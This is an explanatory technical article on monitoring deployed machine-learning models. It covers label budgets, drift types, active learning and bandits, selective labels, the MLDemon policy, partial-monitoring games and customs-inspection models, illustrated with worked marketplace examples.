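# Human review, active learning and reinforcement learning in the monitoring and repair of deployed machine-learning systems

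## Monitoring, labelling and intervening: the basic loop

Monitoring a machine-learning system means checking a trained model after it is deployed and acting when its outputs are wrong. Banks, hospitals, customs services and online platforms run models that make far more decisions in a day than their staff could read. They therefore need rules for choosing the few decisions a person will review and for deciding how to act on the findings. These rules can be a fixed schedule, a statistical test, or a learning algorithm that improves its choices as results come in.

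Engineers call the correct answer for one case a label. Once a model is in use, labels are scarce and usually come from a person or an inspection. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST. Practitioners told them that good labels are often missing after deployment, and that in other cases they come late or cost too much. Formal monitoring is also rare in healthcare, where one might expect it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

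### One day in the loop

In an invented online marketplace, sellers post 10,000 new listings a day, and a deployed model (a trained model whose outputs take effect on real cases) publishes or blocks each one. A monitor, meaning an automated check on the model's inputs, outputs or results, scores each listing by the estimated chance that the model decided wrongly. It also compares the day's listings as a whole with those of an ordinary month. Staff have time to review 100 listings a day. A reviewer reads each one, consults the rules and records the right answer, publish or block, as a label. These 100 labels a day are the marketplace's label budget.

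When a reviewer disagrees with the model, the marketplace can reverse that decision immediately. Analysts can pool the labels to estimate how often the model is right. Engineers can also add the labels to the training data and fit a new version of the model, whose decisions go through the same monitor and reviewers the next day.

*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) describes a similar arrangement for a social-media platform. A model bans posts, a policy (a rule that maps the current situation to an action) forwards some of them to an expert moderator, and the moderator's answers update a running estimate of the model's accuracy. The policy never updates or repairs the model, which shows that choosing which cases to label and deciding when to intervene are separate decisions in the loop.

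### From an alarm to a repair

Labelling uses reviewers' time to gain information, while intervening changes what happens to sellers. A system can do the first well and the second badly. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences by running several designs on a stream of medical images in which the source hospital changes from time to time. A system that only raised alarms detected the changes after 22 time steps, close to the 20 their full controller needed. But it took 210 steps to recover, against 62 for the controller, and had 46 safety violations where the controller had none. Retraining on a fixed schedule is a fairer comparison, because the alarm-only system took no action by design. Scheduled retraining had 9 violations and a total cost of 41.5 units, against 24.6 for the controller.

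Remediation, the action that people or software take on a detected problem, runs from small corrections to a full stop. Ordered by how much of the system's behaviour each one changes, the main kinds are:

1. Correct the single case. A reviewer unblocks one listing and the model stays as it was.
2. Recalibrate the model's probabilities or move a threshold, for example by blocking listings at an estimated 60% chance of a violation instead of 80%.
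3. Hand a class of doubtful cases to people. Passing a case from the automated system to a person is escalation.
4. Adapt the model to recent inputs, or retrain it on fresh labels.
5. Roll back to an earlier version that passed its checks.
6. Restrict the model to certain kinds of case, or suspend it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives hospital examples of the two ends of this list. At one end, a radiologist overrides one wrong reading. At the other, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use.

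Stronger interventions do not always cost more. For their experiments, Lamaakal and colleagues set the cost of recalibration at 0.2 units, a handoff at 0.3, a rollback at 1.5 and a retraining run at 12. They set the cost of one label at 0.05, so a retraining run costs as much as 240 labels.

The cause of a problem matters more than the price when choosing a repair. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes an operator who gets an alert about a mismatched number of data columns and traces it to a change in another service. Reverting the deployment may be the quickest fix in that case. It would not help if a marketplace's rules had changed, because the older model also learned the old rules.

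### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can make a model less accurate. Write X for what the model receives and Y for the correct answer. The joint probability of the two splits into P(X), how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X), how likely each answer is for a given input. In the definitions that *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out, covariate shift changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone, while concept drift does the reverse. (A third kind, label shift, changes the overall share of each answer.)

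Nigenda and colleagues give an example of each from loan approval. In the first, a lender trained a model on applications that always gave the applicant's age, then made age optional. A check on incoming data caught the change. In the second, a lender trained its model when interest rates were high. When rates fell, monthly payments fell too, so applicants with the same income could afford larger loans. The model kept rejecting people it should have accepted, and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes exposed the problem.

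The marketplace example shows why that comparison was necessary. Suppose sellers post 200 listings a day for a certain phone charger, and the model publishes them with 98% confidence. Overall it makes 100 mistakes a day on 10,000 listings, so its accuracy is 99%. On Monday night a regulator recalls the charger. On Tuesday sellers post the same 200 listings with the same words and photographs, and publishing each one is now a mistake. The model makes 300 mistakes that day, and its accuracy drops to 97%. A monitor without labels can compute only functions of X, such as word frequencies, image features, and the model's outputs and confidence. If the distribution of X has not changed, neither has the distribution of any function of X, so no statistic the monitor computes can reveal the drop.

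*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed the argument by simulation. Pure concept drift produced exactly zero change in all of its label-free measures, in every time window and both domains tested. A scheme that requests labels only when the inputs look unusual would also miss this kind of drift.

Input drift, by contrast, is visible but often harmless. Many new listings for Christmas decorations change the inputs without making them harder to judge. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built an alarm for models of tabular data that is designed to react only to harmful shifts. It briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying right on a small set of old labelled cases. These goals conflict when the batch is familiar but hardly interfere when it is unfamiliar,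 in which case the error on the old cases falls further and triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on benign ones. Because it uses new inputs but only old labels, it would still miss the recalled charger.

Mistaking one kind of drift for the other leads to the wrong repair. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) argues that a change in P(Y|X) calls for retraining, while a change in P(X) calls for reweighting the existing data or collecting more, because retraining then wastes labels and can make the model's probabilities less reliable. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to test separately for changed data and lost performance, which follows from the same distinction.

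### Choosing cases: uncertainty, bandits and reinforcement learning

Active learning means choosing the cases whose labels should improve the model most. The best-known method, uncertainty sampling, sends reviewers the cases on which the model is least confident. Suppose a model gives three listings a 99%, 52% and 3% chance of breaking the rules. Their entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is about 0.08, 1.00 and 0.19 bits respectively, so the reviewer gets the listing at 52%. In *Active learning for data streams*, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2023) survey alternatives, including picking cases on which several models disagree and cases unlike any already labelled. They also point out that a live system may have to decide whether to request a label for each case as it arrives, without knowing whether a more informative one is coming. A marketplace that can wait until evening avoids this problem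 by ranking the whole day's listings.

Uncertainty sampling selects cases near the model's boundary between publish and block. Confident mistakes lie far from that boundary, so a reviewer would not see the recalled charger, which the model misclassified with 98% confidence.

A bandit is an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options and learns the result only of the option it chose. The marketplace could treat product categories as options and count each mistake that a review uncovers as a reward of 1. Always reviewing the category with the best record is exploitation. Reviewing another category for what it may teach is exploration. The upper-confidence-bound rule combines them: give each option its average reward so far plus a bonus for how little anyone has tried it, then pick the highest total. In the standard version the total for option i is

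mᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where mᵢ is the option's average reward, nᵢ the number of times the algorithm has chosen it, and t the number of choices overall. Say that after 1,000 reviews the marketplace has checked 900 toy listings, 10% of them mistakes, and 100 cosmetics listings, 4% of them mistakes. Toys score 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. Cosmetics score 0.04 + 0.37 = 0.41, and get the next review despite the worse record. If the 4% rate holds, a little over 300 further reviews shrink the bonus until the two categories are level. The rule assumes steady rates, so under drift it needs some way of discounting old results.

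The controller of Lamaakal and colleagues also uses an upper confidence bound, but to decide when to stop, whereas a bandit uses one to encourage trying an option. The controller's bound is the highest error rate that is plausible given the labels, and the system falls back to a safe mode when the bound exceeds 20%.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a policy whose actions also affect later situations. A bandit is enough if the case a reviewer opens today doesn't change tomorrow's cases, which is roughly true of choosing between toys and cosmetics. Retraining, however, affects later days. If a retraining run takes 12 hours of staff time today and saves one hour a day for the next 30 days, an algorithm that compares only the hours spent and saved today will never retrain, while one that adds up later rewards calculates a net gain of 18 hours. Banning sellers also has delayed effects,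 because the remaining sellers change what they post.

If the engineers knew those effects in advance, they could calculate the best plan. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the system has to discover them by trial. Trials on live sellers are expensive, so developers often train the system on simulations or past records. Many systems use simpler methods that don't solve the long-run problem. Lamaakal and colleagues, for example, score each repair by its predicted immediate benefit minus its cost, and impose waiting periods between retraining runs.

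### What the reviewers never see

Each of these methods determines which labels will exist. Statisticians call labels selective when the correct answers are known only for the cases that a system chose to have checked. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal treatment in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and a related, older problem in medicine, verification bias, to Begg and Greenes in 1983. Verification bias arises when doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, and the accuracy figures are wrong for everyone else. Courts and banks have the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody observes how a detained defendant would have behaved on release, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

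On the Tuesday after the recall, the marketplace's model makes 300 mistakes, 100 of familiar kinds and 200 on charger listings. The monitor gives each charger listing a 2% chance of being a mistake, which puts all of them far down the ranking. Managers have told the reviewers to check the 100 highest-scored listings, and 60 of these are mistakes. In a random audit sample, by contrast, cases are chosen by chance alone, with known probabilities.

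| | 100 highest-scored listings | 100 random listings |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found, on average | 60 | 3 |
| Recalled chargers among them | 0 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting at least one recalled charger | 0% | about 87% |
| Estimate of the model's overall error rate | none | 3%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.5% if reviewers find 3 mistakes |

The 60% hit rate looks good, but it would be the same if the number of chargers doubled, because none of the week's 700 reviews covers a charger. Retraining on those labels would not help, for the same reason. This is an oversight gap, a kind of failure that the design gives people no reliable way to notice. Reviewing the top 100 listings corrects 60 wrong decisions and gives staff a good deal of evidence about how well the monitor ranks familiar mistakes, but almost none about the other 9,900 listings. On the labels alone, the day's total could be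 anything from 60 to 9,960 mistakes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) works out such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, and shows which further labels would narrow them most for their cost.

The gap can also maintain itself. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the system learns the true answer for a case only if the case's score passes a threshold, so a case that wrongly scores low produces no evidence of the error. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that screen their own possible actions, and states that escaping it requires every case to keep a nonzero chance of being observed. Adding randomness only among the cases above the threshold does not meet that condition.

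Random review meets it, but finds only 3 mistakes a day where the ranked list finds 60. One day's sample is also too small to show that the error rate has tripled since Monday, because chance could easily produce 1 mistake in 100 on one day and 3 in 100 on another. Over a week the expected counts are 7 and 21, a difference that chance would seldom produce. A sample with no mistakes doesn't rule out a substantial error rate either. Oda reports no errors in 40 test runs of a drift detector and adds that the true rate could still be about 9%. By the same calculation, if 100 random listings contained no mistakes, the true rate could still be 3.6%, or 360 mistakes a day. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 listings has a 1% chance of appearing in any given day's sample.

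Even a small random sample can reveal a pattern, an advantage the arithmetic does not include. A reviewer who opens two recalled chargers in a morning may recognise the pattern and can then search for the rest. A marketplace would therefore do well to divide its budget, perhaps into 80 ranked reviews and 20 random ones. Analysts can pool the two sets for a single estimate if they weight each case by its probability of selection.

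### Three places for a person

So far the marketplace's reviewers have worked after the fact. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing. They call the role a gate if each decision waits for the person's approval, and a switch if the decision goes ahead unless the person steps in. The difference can be small on a screen. A gate becomes a switch if the computer, instead of waiting for its operator to agree, acts unless the operator objects within ten seconds.

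A person who reviews decisions afterwards, from daily logs or weekly audits, is also outside the chain of decisions and can change only later ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied such a case, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. People can also set limits beforehand, such as a list of products that the model may never publish.

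Volume often determines the choice. At two minutes a listing, approving all 10,000 would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 100 would take one person less than half a day. Each role also fails in a different way. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approvers start rubber-stamping when the queue is long, watchers lose vigilance, and people who review only aggregate results learn late of harm to individuals.

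*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, describes cases where having a person present made little difference. Advisers in Polish job centres had the authority to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

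The mammogram result matters for labels as well as safety. Having a person approve every decision would give every case a label and so avoid selective labels, but those labels may not be independent of the model. If reviewers lean towards the answer on the screen, they will be most likely to approve the model's errors when it shows high confidence. Hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own keeps the label independent but slows each review.

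## MLDemon: deciding when to pay for labels

MLDemon buys labels in batches and waits longer between batches while the evidence suggests that the model's accuracy is steady. By contrast, a marketplace that reviews 20 random listings every day spends as much in a quiet week as in the week of a product recall. Ginart and colleagues tested MLDemon against simpler rules and also worked out the fewest labels any method could manage with if conditions change slowly.

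### Pricing labels against errors

Cases arrive one at a time, numbered t = 1 to T, where T is the number the model handles before its owner replaces it. The model f receives an input Xₜ, and nobody knows the correct answer Yₜ unless the monitor pays an expert for it. The model's accuracy at that moment, μₜ, is the probability that f(Xₜ) equals Yₜ. At each step the monitoring policy sets aₜ to 1 to buy the label, or to 0 to go without, and reports an estimate of the current accuracy, μ̂ₜ. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

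L = cQ + R

Here Q is the share of cases labelled, the average of aₜ. R, the monitoring risk, is the average penalty for wrong estimates. The constant c converts Q into units of error. If c is 0.5, labelling 2% of cases counts as much as misjudging the accuracy by one percentage point on average.

If the owner wants to know the accuracy, R is the average of |μ̂ₜ − μₜ|. If the owner only needs to know whether accuracy is above a threshold ρ, the penalty is zero when the estimate is on the same side of ρ as the true accuracy, and |ρ − μₜ| when it is on the wrong side. With a threshold of 95%, an estimate of 96% has a penalty of 0.01 when the true accuracy is 94%, and 0.15 when it is 80%. An estimate of 60% has no penalty in either case, because the true accuracy is also below the threshold. A cruder version sets the penalty to 1 whenever the estimate is on the wrong side.

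### Three policies

Periodic querying buys labels for n cases in a row, waits for a fixed number of cases, and then buys n more. Until the next batch is complete, it reports the model's accuracy on the previous batch. With batches of 35 and a budget of 1% of cases, each wait lasts 3,465 cases.

Detector-triggered labelling, which Yu, Wang and Príncipe proposed in 2018 under the name request-and-reverify, buys labels in response to an anomaly signal rather than on a schedule. Software computes the signal by comparing recent inputs with those from around the last batch of labels. The signal might be the change in the model's average confidence, for example. If it reaches a fixed threshold, the policy buys a new batch. Otherwise the policy repeats its old estimate of the model's accuracy. The weakness of this method is that the signal may not reflect a change in accuracy. The literature review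 *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that a shift in a model's predictions is observable without labels but does not by itself establish that the model performs worse.

MLDemon keeps the timetable and uses the detector to lengthen the waits, after checking the detector against labels:

1. It buys a batch of n labels and calculates the accuracy.
2. It records how far accuracy has moved since the previous batch, along with the size of the anomaly signal, and fits a straight line through all such pairs so far.
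3. It waits for the scheduled number of cases.
4. It then calculates how likely the old estimate is to be still within a tolerated error, ε. One probability, p₁, comes from the labels alone and falls as they age. Another, p₂, comes from the fitted line and the current anomaly signal.
5. It combines the two. If the result is at least 1 − ε, it waits for one more case and repeats step 4. If not, it buys the next batch.

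The combined probability is

p = q · p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] + (1 − q) · p₁

where q is the owner's prior belief that the detector is informative at all. Suppose ε is 0.05, q is 0.8 and the labels alone give 90%. If the line gives 80%, the combined figure is about 96% and the wait continues. If past signals and past changes in accuracy had little to do with each other, the line forecasts poorly. At 50% it adds nothing, the combined figure stays at 90%, and MLDemon buys labels on schedule.

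In the threshold task, MLDemon also uses the distance between the estimated accuracy and the threshold ρ. If ρ is 80%, a model that was 99% accurate last week is unlikely to have fallen below it today, so MLDemon can delay the next batch of labels.

### Why halving the error costs eight times the labels

If conditions could change arbitrarily fast, old labels would provide no information about the present. Ginart and colleagues therefore assume that the probability of any event changes by at most Δ from one case to the next, so accuracy also changes by at most Δ per case.

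The random error of an average over n labels shrinks as 1/√n, so estimating accuracy to within ε takes a batch of about 1/ε² labels. Accuracy can change by ε in about ε/Δ cases, after which the batch is out of date. Replacing the batch that often means labelling a share of about Δ/ε³ of all cases. The full result, Δ·log(1/ε)/ε³, includes a logarithm because the estimate has to hold with high probability.

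Take a marketplace with 10,000 listings a day whose accuracy can drift by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, so that Δ is 0.0000001. For ε = 0.10, Δ/ε³ is 0.0001. For ε = 0.05 it is 0.0008, eight times as much, and the logarithm raises the ratio to about ten. These figures leave out constant factors. With the constants from the paper's appendix, periodic querying needs the following:

| Tolerated error | Labels per batch | Wait between batches | Average labels per day |
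|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,348 | 30 days | 45 |
| 5 points | 6,640 | 15 days | 424 |
| 2.5 points | 31,550 | 7.5 days | 2,961 |

The last step is about sevenfold because the batches now take up much of the time. A marketplace with 100 reviews a day could guarantee an error of at most about 8 percentage points, which is little use for a model that is normally 99% accurate. Actual errors would usually be much smaller, because the formula allows for the most unpredictable case, a model that is right half the time, and a very accurate model's results vary far less.

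The rate also explains the main theorem. Ignoring the logarithm, the loss is roughly ε + cΔ/ε³. Reducing ε makes the estimates more accurate but sharply increases the cost of labels. The sum is smallest when ε is proportional to Δ^(1/4), and the loss is then of the same order, so drift that is 16 times slower halves the loss. In the worst case, periodic querying and MLDemon both achieve this order of loss, up to logarithmic factors, and no policy can improve on it.

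Detector-triggered labelling has no comparable guarantee, however slow the drift. The proof uses a stream whose inputs gradually change until they are all identical, which makes the anomaly signal constant. If the signal is above the threshold, the policy buys labels forever, and if it is below, the policy never buys another, even if the correct answers then change. In both cases, the loss stays above a level that doesn't shrink with Δ.

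MLDemon's advantage over periodic querying thus depends on a good detector or a comfortable margin. In the most favourable streams, it estimates accuracy with between 23% and 47% of the labels that periodic querying uses. In the threshold task, if accuracy drifts randomly, the label rate falls from order Δ/ε³ to order Δ/ε².

If the setting q is 1 − ε or higher, MLDemon can, in theory, stop buying labels altogether on some streams. The paper calls this dangerous, yet recommends setting q to exactly 1 − ε. The pseudocode separately limits how long MLDemon can wait between label purchases, and an engineer who implements the method should keep that limit.

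### Label savings on three data streams

Ginart and colleagues tested the policies on a spam filter, a rain forecaster and a face-recognition system. The spam stream was 7,300 emails from a real inbox in the early 2000s, in date order. The weather stream had 45,000 Australian records collected over several years. For the 40,000 face images, the researchers simulated a pandemic by raising the share of people wearing masks from 10% to 99%. They requested labels in batches of 35 and compared how many labels each policy needed to reach the same average error.

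MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than periodic querying and about a third fewer than detector-triggered labelling. On the weather data it saved nothing over periodic querying, because the detector predicted accuracy too poorly for MLDemon to lengthen the interval between queries. On the spam data it saved a little at the stricter error target and more at the looser one. The saving was largest on the face data, because masks are easy to detect in the inputs. In one illustrated run, MLDemon requested 11 batches of labels, compared with 17 for periodic querying, and had roughly the same error.

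Detector-triggered labelling also missed the early, gradual decline in face recognition and bought labels only near the end, when the large change occurred. In one run on the spam data, it bought three times as many labels as the other two policies but accumulated 72% more error.

These improvements are modest, and the error targets were undemanding. The targets were between about 6 and 10 percentage points, while a monitor that never bought a label and just repeated the starting accuracy would have been off by 10 to 13. The experiments don't test the theorem, because with batches of 35 the paper's formula guarantees only that the error will not exceed about 44 points. They also assumed that experts answer instantly and are always right.

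### When the change is sudden

The argument for assuming gradual drift is that many systems handle hundreds or thousands of queries an hour, while many real changes take days or weeks. This assumption fits a slow change in what sellers offer, but not the phone charger recall, which cut the marketplace's accuracy by 2 points between one listing and the next. That drop is 200,000 times the Δ used in the table. With a Δ large enough to cover it, the formulas give no useful guarantee at any label rate.

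The policies would still run, and the next batch of labels would reveal a large drop. But with a 5-point tolerance, the timetable can leave 15 days between batches. MLDemon can take longer, because its detector can postpone a batch but cannot bring one forward. Postponing saves labels while the model is performing well, but it also delays the discovery of a break the detector cannot see. The paper's bounds put the longest postponement in this example between 17 and 50 days.

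The delay would barely change the loss L, because L averages over the model's whole life. If a fault cuts accuracy from 99% to 59% and nobody notices for 15 days, the average error over a year rises by only 1.6 points. For an owner who fears sudden failures, the time from the fault to the alarm is a better measure.

In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) studies that delay under a limit on false alarms and proves that a rule which uses only earlier labels to decide when to label has a worst-case delay about 1/b cases longer than a rule that labels everything, where b is the share of cases the first rule labels in normal times. The extra delay comes from the gap between labels. If a monitor labels every hundredth case and the break comes just after a label, 99 cases pass before the next one. A rule that uses the inputs can start labelling within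 that gap if the break changes the inputs, but otherwise every rule has the same delay.

Cao's experiments used models trained on Californian census data. After 500 simulated switches to data from Nebraska, the error rate of a model of commuting times rose from 31% to 44%. In a second test, Cao flipped some of the correct answers and left the inputs alone, which raised the error rate to 39%. The average number of cases before an alarm, with b at 1%, was:

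| Labelling rule | Switch to Nebraska | Flipped answers, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | 803 | 2,700 |
| Random 1% throughout | 77,356 | 185,319 (no alarm in 364 of 500 runs) |
| Triggered by earlier labels | 5,623 | 11,052 |
| Triggered by inputs | 838 | 191,466 (no alarm in 411 of 500 runs) |
| Hybrid of the two triggers | 841 | 18,634 |

Runs without an alarm count as 200,000 cases, the length of the test. Random sampling is slow because it needs around 800 labels to prove the rise in error, which takes about 80,000 cases at one label per hundred. The other rules label heavily once there are signs that error may have risen. The theorem's unavoidable wait explains little of the gap between 5,623 and 838, since 1/b is only 100 cases here. It is an open question whether a better rule based on earlier labels could close most of that gap.

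The hybrid shares a flaw with the input trigger, although it looks like the best choice in the table. When Cao switched the commuting model to Alaska, where its error rate was slightly lower than in California, both rules sent more than 99.9% of cases for labelling. The 1% budget applied only while the inputs looked normal. After a harmless change, a marketplace with staff for 100 reviews a day would exceed that capacity on the first morning.

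### Apple tasting and other games with hidden results

Long before MLDemon, theorists studied the choice between acting and accepting a loss to gain information, under the name partial monitoring. In a partial-monitoring game, a player picks an action, suffers a loss without seeing it, and receives a signal that may or may not reveal what happened. The measure of success is regret, the extra loss compared with always playing the best single action.

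In the apple tasting problem, a sorter either ships each apple or bites into it. Biting a rotten apple wastes nothing, because it had to be thrown out anyway. Biting a good one wastes it, and shipping a rotten one loses a customer. Because only a bite reveals whether an apple is rotten, a sorter who ships everything never discovers a bad batch. This is the selective labels problem again.

In the label-efficient game, the player can guess "good", guess "bad" or ask an expert. A guess has a loss of 0 if right and 1 if wrong, while asking always has a loss of 1. The player gets no feedback on guesses.

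The games differ in whether the best action in a single round can also reveal information. In apple tasting, biting is the best action when most apples are rotten, so the sorter sometimes learns without having to choose a worse action. In the label-efficient game, asking the expert is never the best action in a single round, since even a coin toss has an average loss of only 0.5. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) places apple tasting among the "easy" games, where the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as √T. In "hard" games such as the label-efficient one, it grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 versus 10,000 over a million rounds. *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (Heuillet, Ahmad and Durand, 2024) classes the monitoring problem of Ginart and colleagues as hard, which makes sense because its labels provide information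 but never correct a decision.

Heuillet and colleagues also turned the theory into a monitor. Each time a deployed classifier predicts a given class, the monitor either verifies the prediction, at a cost of 1, or accepts it unchecked. Accepting an error costs 1/τ, where τ is the highest acceptable error rate. If τ is 5%, each missed error costs 20. Accepting a prediction unchecked then costs 0.6 on average if the class has a 3% error rate, and 1.6 if it has an 8% error rate, so verification costs less on average only for classes with error rates above τ.

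In simulations with ten classes, their algorithm identified the bad classes about as well as a fixed programme of checks, with 15% to 73% fewer verifications. The largest savings came at the loosest limit, 20%. The simulated error rates never changed, so the result applies more to finding the classes a model handles badly than to detecting deterioration.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) examines when learners that can choose the order of the cases make mistakes that approach zero as a share of all rounds.

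### What has changed since 2025

Some recent methods keep the assumption of gradual change and try to use each label for longer. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) matches each new set of inputs to the most similar inputs in the previous set and carries the original labels forward. The possible error grows with every step, so when the method's measure of uncertainty passes a limit, it requests labels for the cases that contribute most to that uncertainty. When drift was slow, the method estimated performance better than estimates based on the model's confidence did. But it would match Tuesday's listing for the recalled charger to Monday's identical one and carry over the label "publish" with little uncertainty, so it would not request a new label.

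*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) goes further with a monitor that uses no labels. The monitor tracks disagreement among plausible versions of a model to avoid flagging harmless shifts. Its guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about how the data change.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, drop the assumption of gradual drift. They can do so because their guarantee is weaker than MLDemon's. It limits false alarms but does not ensure that the estimate is close at every moment. Their method uses a second model to label many cases and a few human labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model finds mistakes in 2% of 1,500 listings. On another 100 listings, it finds 1 mistake and human reviewers find 3. The correction is therefore 2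 percentage points, which raises the estimated error rate to 4%. A poor second model makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it.

The combined method raised the alarm only modestly sooner than human labels alone. In a test with a question-answering language model, average error passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with human labels alone, at about step 500 with the combined method, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model and a tuned weighting. Stronger labelling models gave earlier alarms, so the models of late 2026 should shorten the delay further.

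The method tracks average error since deployment, so it can be slow to detect a recent increase. If a model runs for a year with 1% errors and then jumps to 3%, the running average takes another year to pass 2%. Zhang and colleagues designed it for persistent deterioration and leave momentary violations to other methods.

Other work addresses which cases to label after the decision to buy labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) divides cases into groups, samples more heavily where errors seem likely, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. Even a simple version helps. Suppose 80 of a day's 100 mistakes fall among 1,000 doubtful listings and 20 among the other 9,000. Splitting 100 reviews equally between the two groups estimates the error rate about as precisely as 200 random reviews.

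*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that uniform random sampling can be competitive with active selection when an evaluator wants an error margin that stays valid at every step.

The controller of Lamaakal and colleagues relies on uniform sampling for its guarantee. When it detects signs of drift, it labels a larger number of recent cases, but it still chooses them at random. Cao points out that acting on the highest plausible error rate protects against overlooking a bad model but not against false alarms. Even if 10 out of 10 answers are correct, an error rate of 26% is still plausible at 95% confidence. If the owner had set the limit at 20%, this would trigger a fallback when nothing is wrong.

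## Customs inspection: mixing suspicious and uncertain shipments

Customs inspection resembles apple tasting, because officers find out whether a shipment is fraudulent only by opening it. An inspection can also pay for itself, since officers charge extra duty on the frauds they find. A customs service therefore has to weigh the duty an inspection may bring in now against how much the result may improve the model that selects later inspections.

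Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, studied this choice with the World Customs Organization (WCO), the intergovernmental body for customs services, and partner countries including Nigeria. Importers declare each item's price, weight, quantity, tariff code and country of origin, and the most common fraud is understating the value. Most customs offices open only about 1% to 5% of imports.

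In this set-up, a model selects a share of each week's declarations for officers to inspect. The officers record whether each item was fraudulent and how much extra duty it yielded. The model then retrains on all the labels collected so far, which cover only inspected items. The goal is to maximize total revenue over all weeks, which may mean collecting less in the current week.

### DATE: ranking shipments by suspicion

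Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *DATE*, built the model that ranks the shipments. It works in three stages:

1. It trains 100 small decision trees to recognise fraud. Each tree matches a declaration to one rule, such as "weight over 100 kg and quantity over 5".
2. A neural network learns how much attention each of the 100 matched rules deserves, given the importer and the type of goods.
3. From the weighted rules, the importer and the tariff code, the network predicts the probability of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would bring in.

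The researchers trained DATE on Nigerian imports from 2013 to 2016 and tested it on imports from 2017, 2.2% of which were fraudulent. Of the 1% of items with the highest fraud scores, 92.7% were fraudulent, and these accounted for 45% of all the extra duty that could be collected. Ranking items by predicted duty instead raised the share of extra duty to 49% but lowered the proportion of selected items that were fraudulent to 82%.

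These results probably overstate the model's performance. Nigerian officers inspected nearly everything, so DATE learned from almost four years of complete labels, which a customs service that opens 5% of shipments would never have. Because of a technical fault, the researchers also received the values of fraudulent imports as corrected by officers, not as declared by importers. The recorded values of frauds were on average 66% higher than those of a typical import, and DATE may have learned to recognise the corrections. The researchers ran robustness checks on rescaled values and expected a live test to remove the problem.

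### bATE and gATE: choosing the uncertain shipments

The hybrid selector assigns 90% of inspections to the shipments with the highest DATE fraud scores. It uses the other 10% for exploration, with a method called bATE that selects uncertain, varied and valuable shipments from the rest.

To measure uncertainty, bATE treats DATE's own guess as if it were the right answer: fraud if the score is at least 0.5, otherwise not. It then calculates how much the last layer of the model would change if it trained on that answer. The result is a list of numbers called a gradient embedding. Leaving out the bookkeeping for the two classes, it is

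g = S · (p − c) · z

where p is the fraud score, c is the guess (1 or 0), and z is DATE's numerical description of the shipment. A score of 0.95 leaves a gap of only 0.05 between p and c, while a score of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.5. Uncertain shipments therefore have long embeddings.

The factor S makes the embedding longer for uncertain and valuable shipments:

S = u · log(r + ε), with u = 1 − 1.8 · |p − 0.5|

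Here r is the predicted extra duty and ε a small constant. The uncertainty weight u is 1 when the score is 0.5 and falls to 0.1 when the score is 0 or 1. Three invented shipments show the effect, if their descriptions z are equally long:

| Fraud score | Predicted extra duty | u | S | Relative length of embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $100 | 1.00 | 4.6 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 | $10,000 | 1.00 | 9.2 | 4.61 |
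| 0.95 | $10,000 | 0.19 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

A hundredfold increase in duty only doubles the length because the formula uses the logarithm of the duty. This keeps a few very expensive shipments from dominating the selection. Uncertainty has a much larger effect because it changes the length through both the gap and u.

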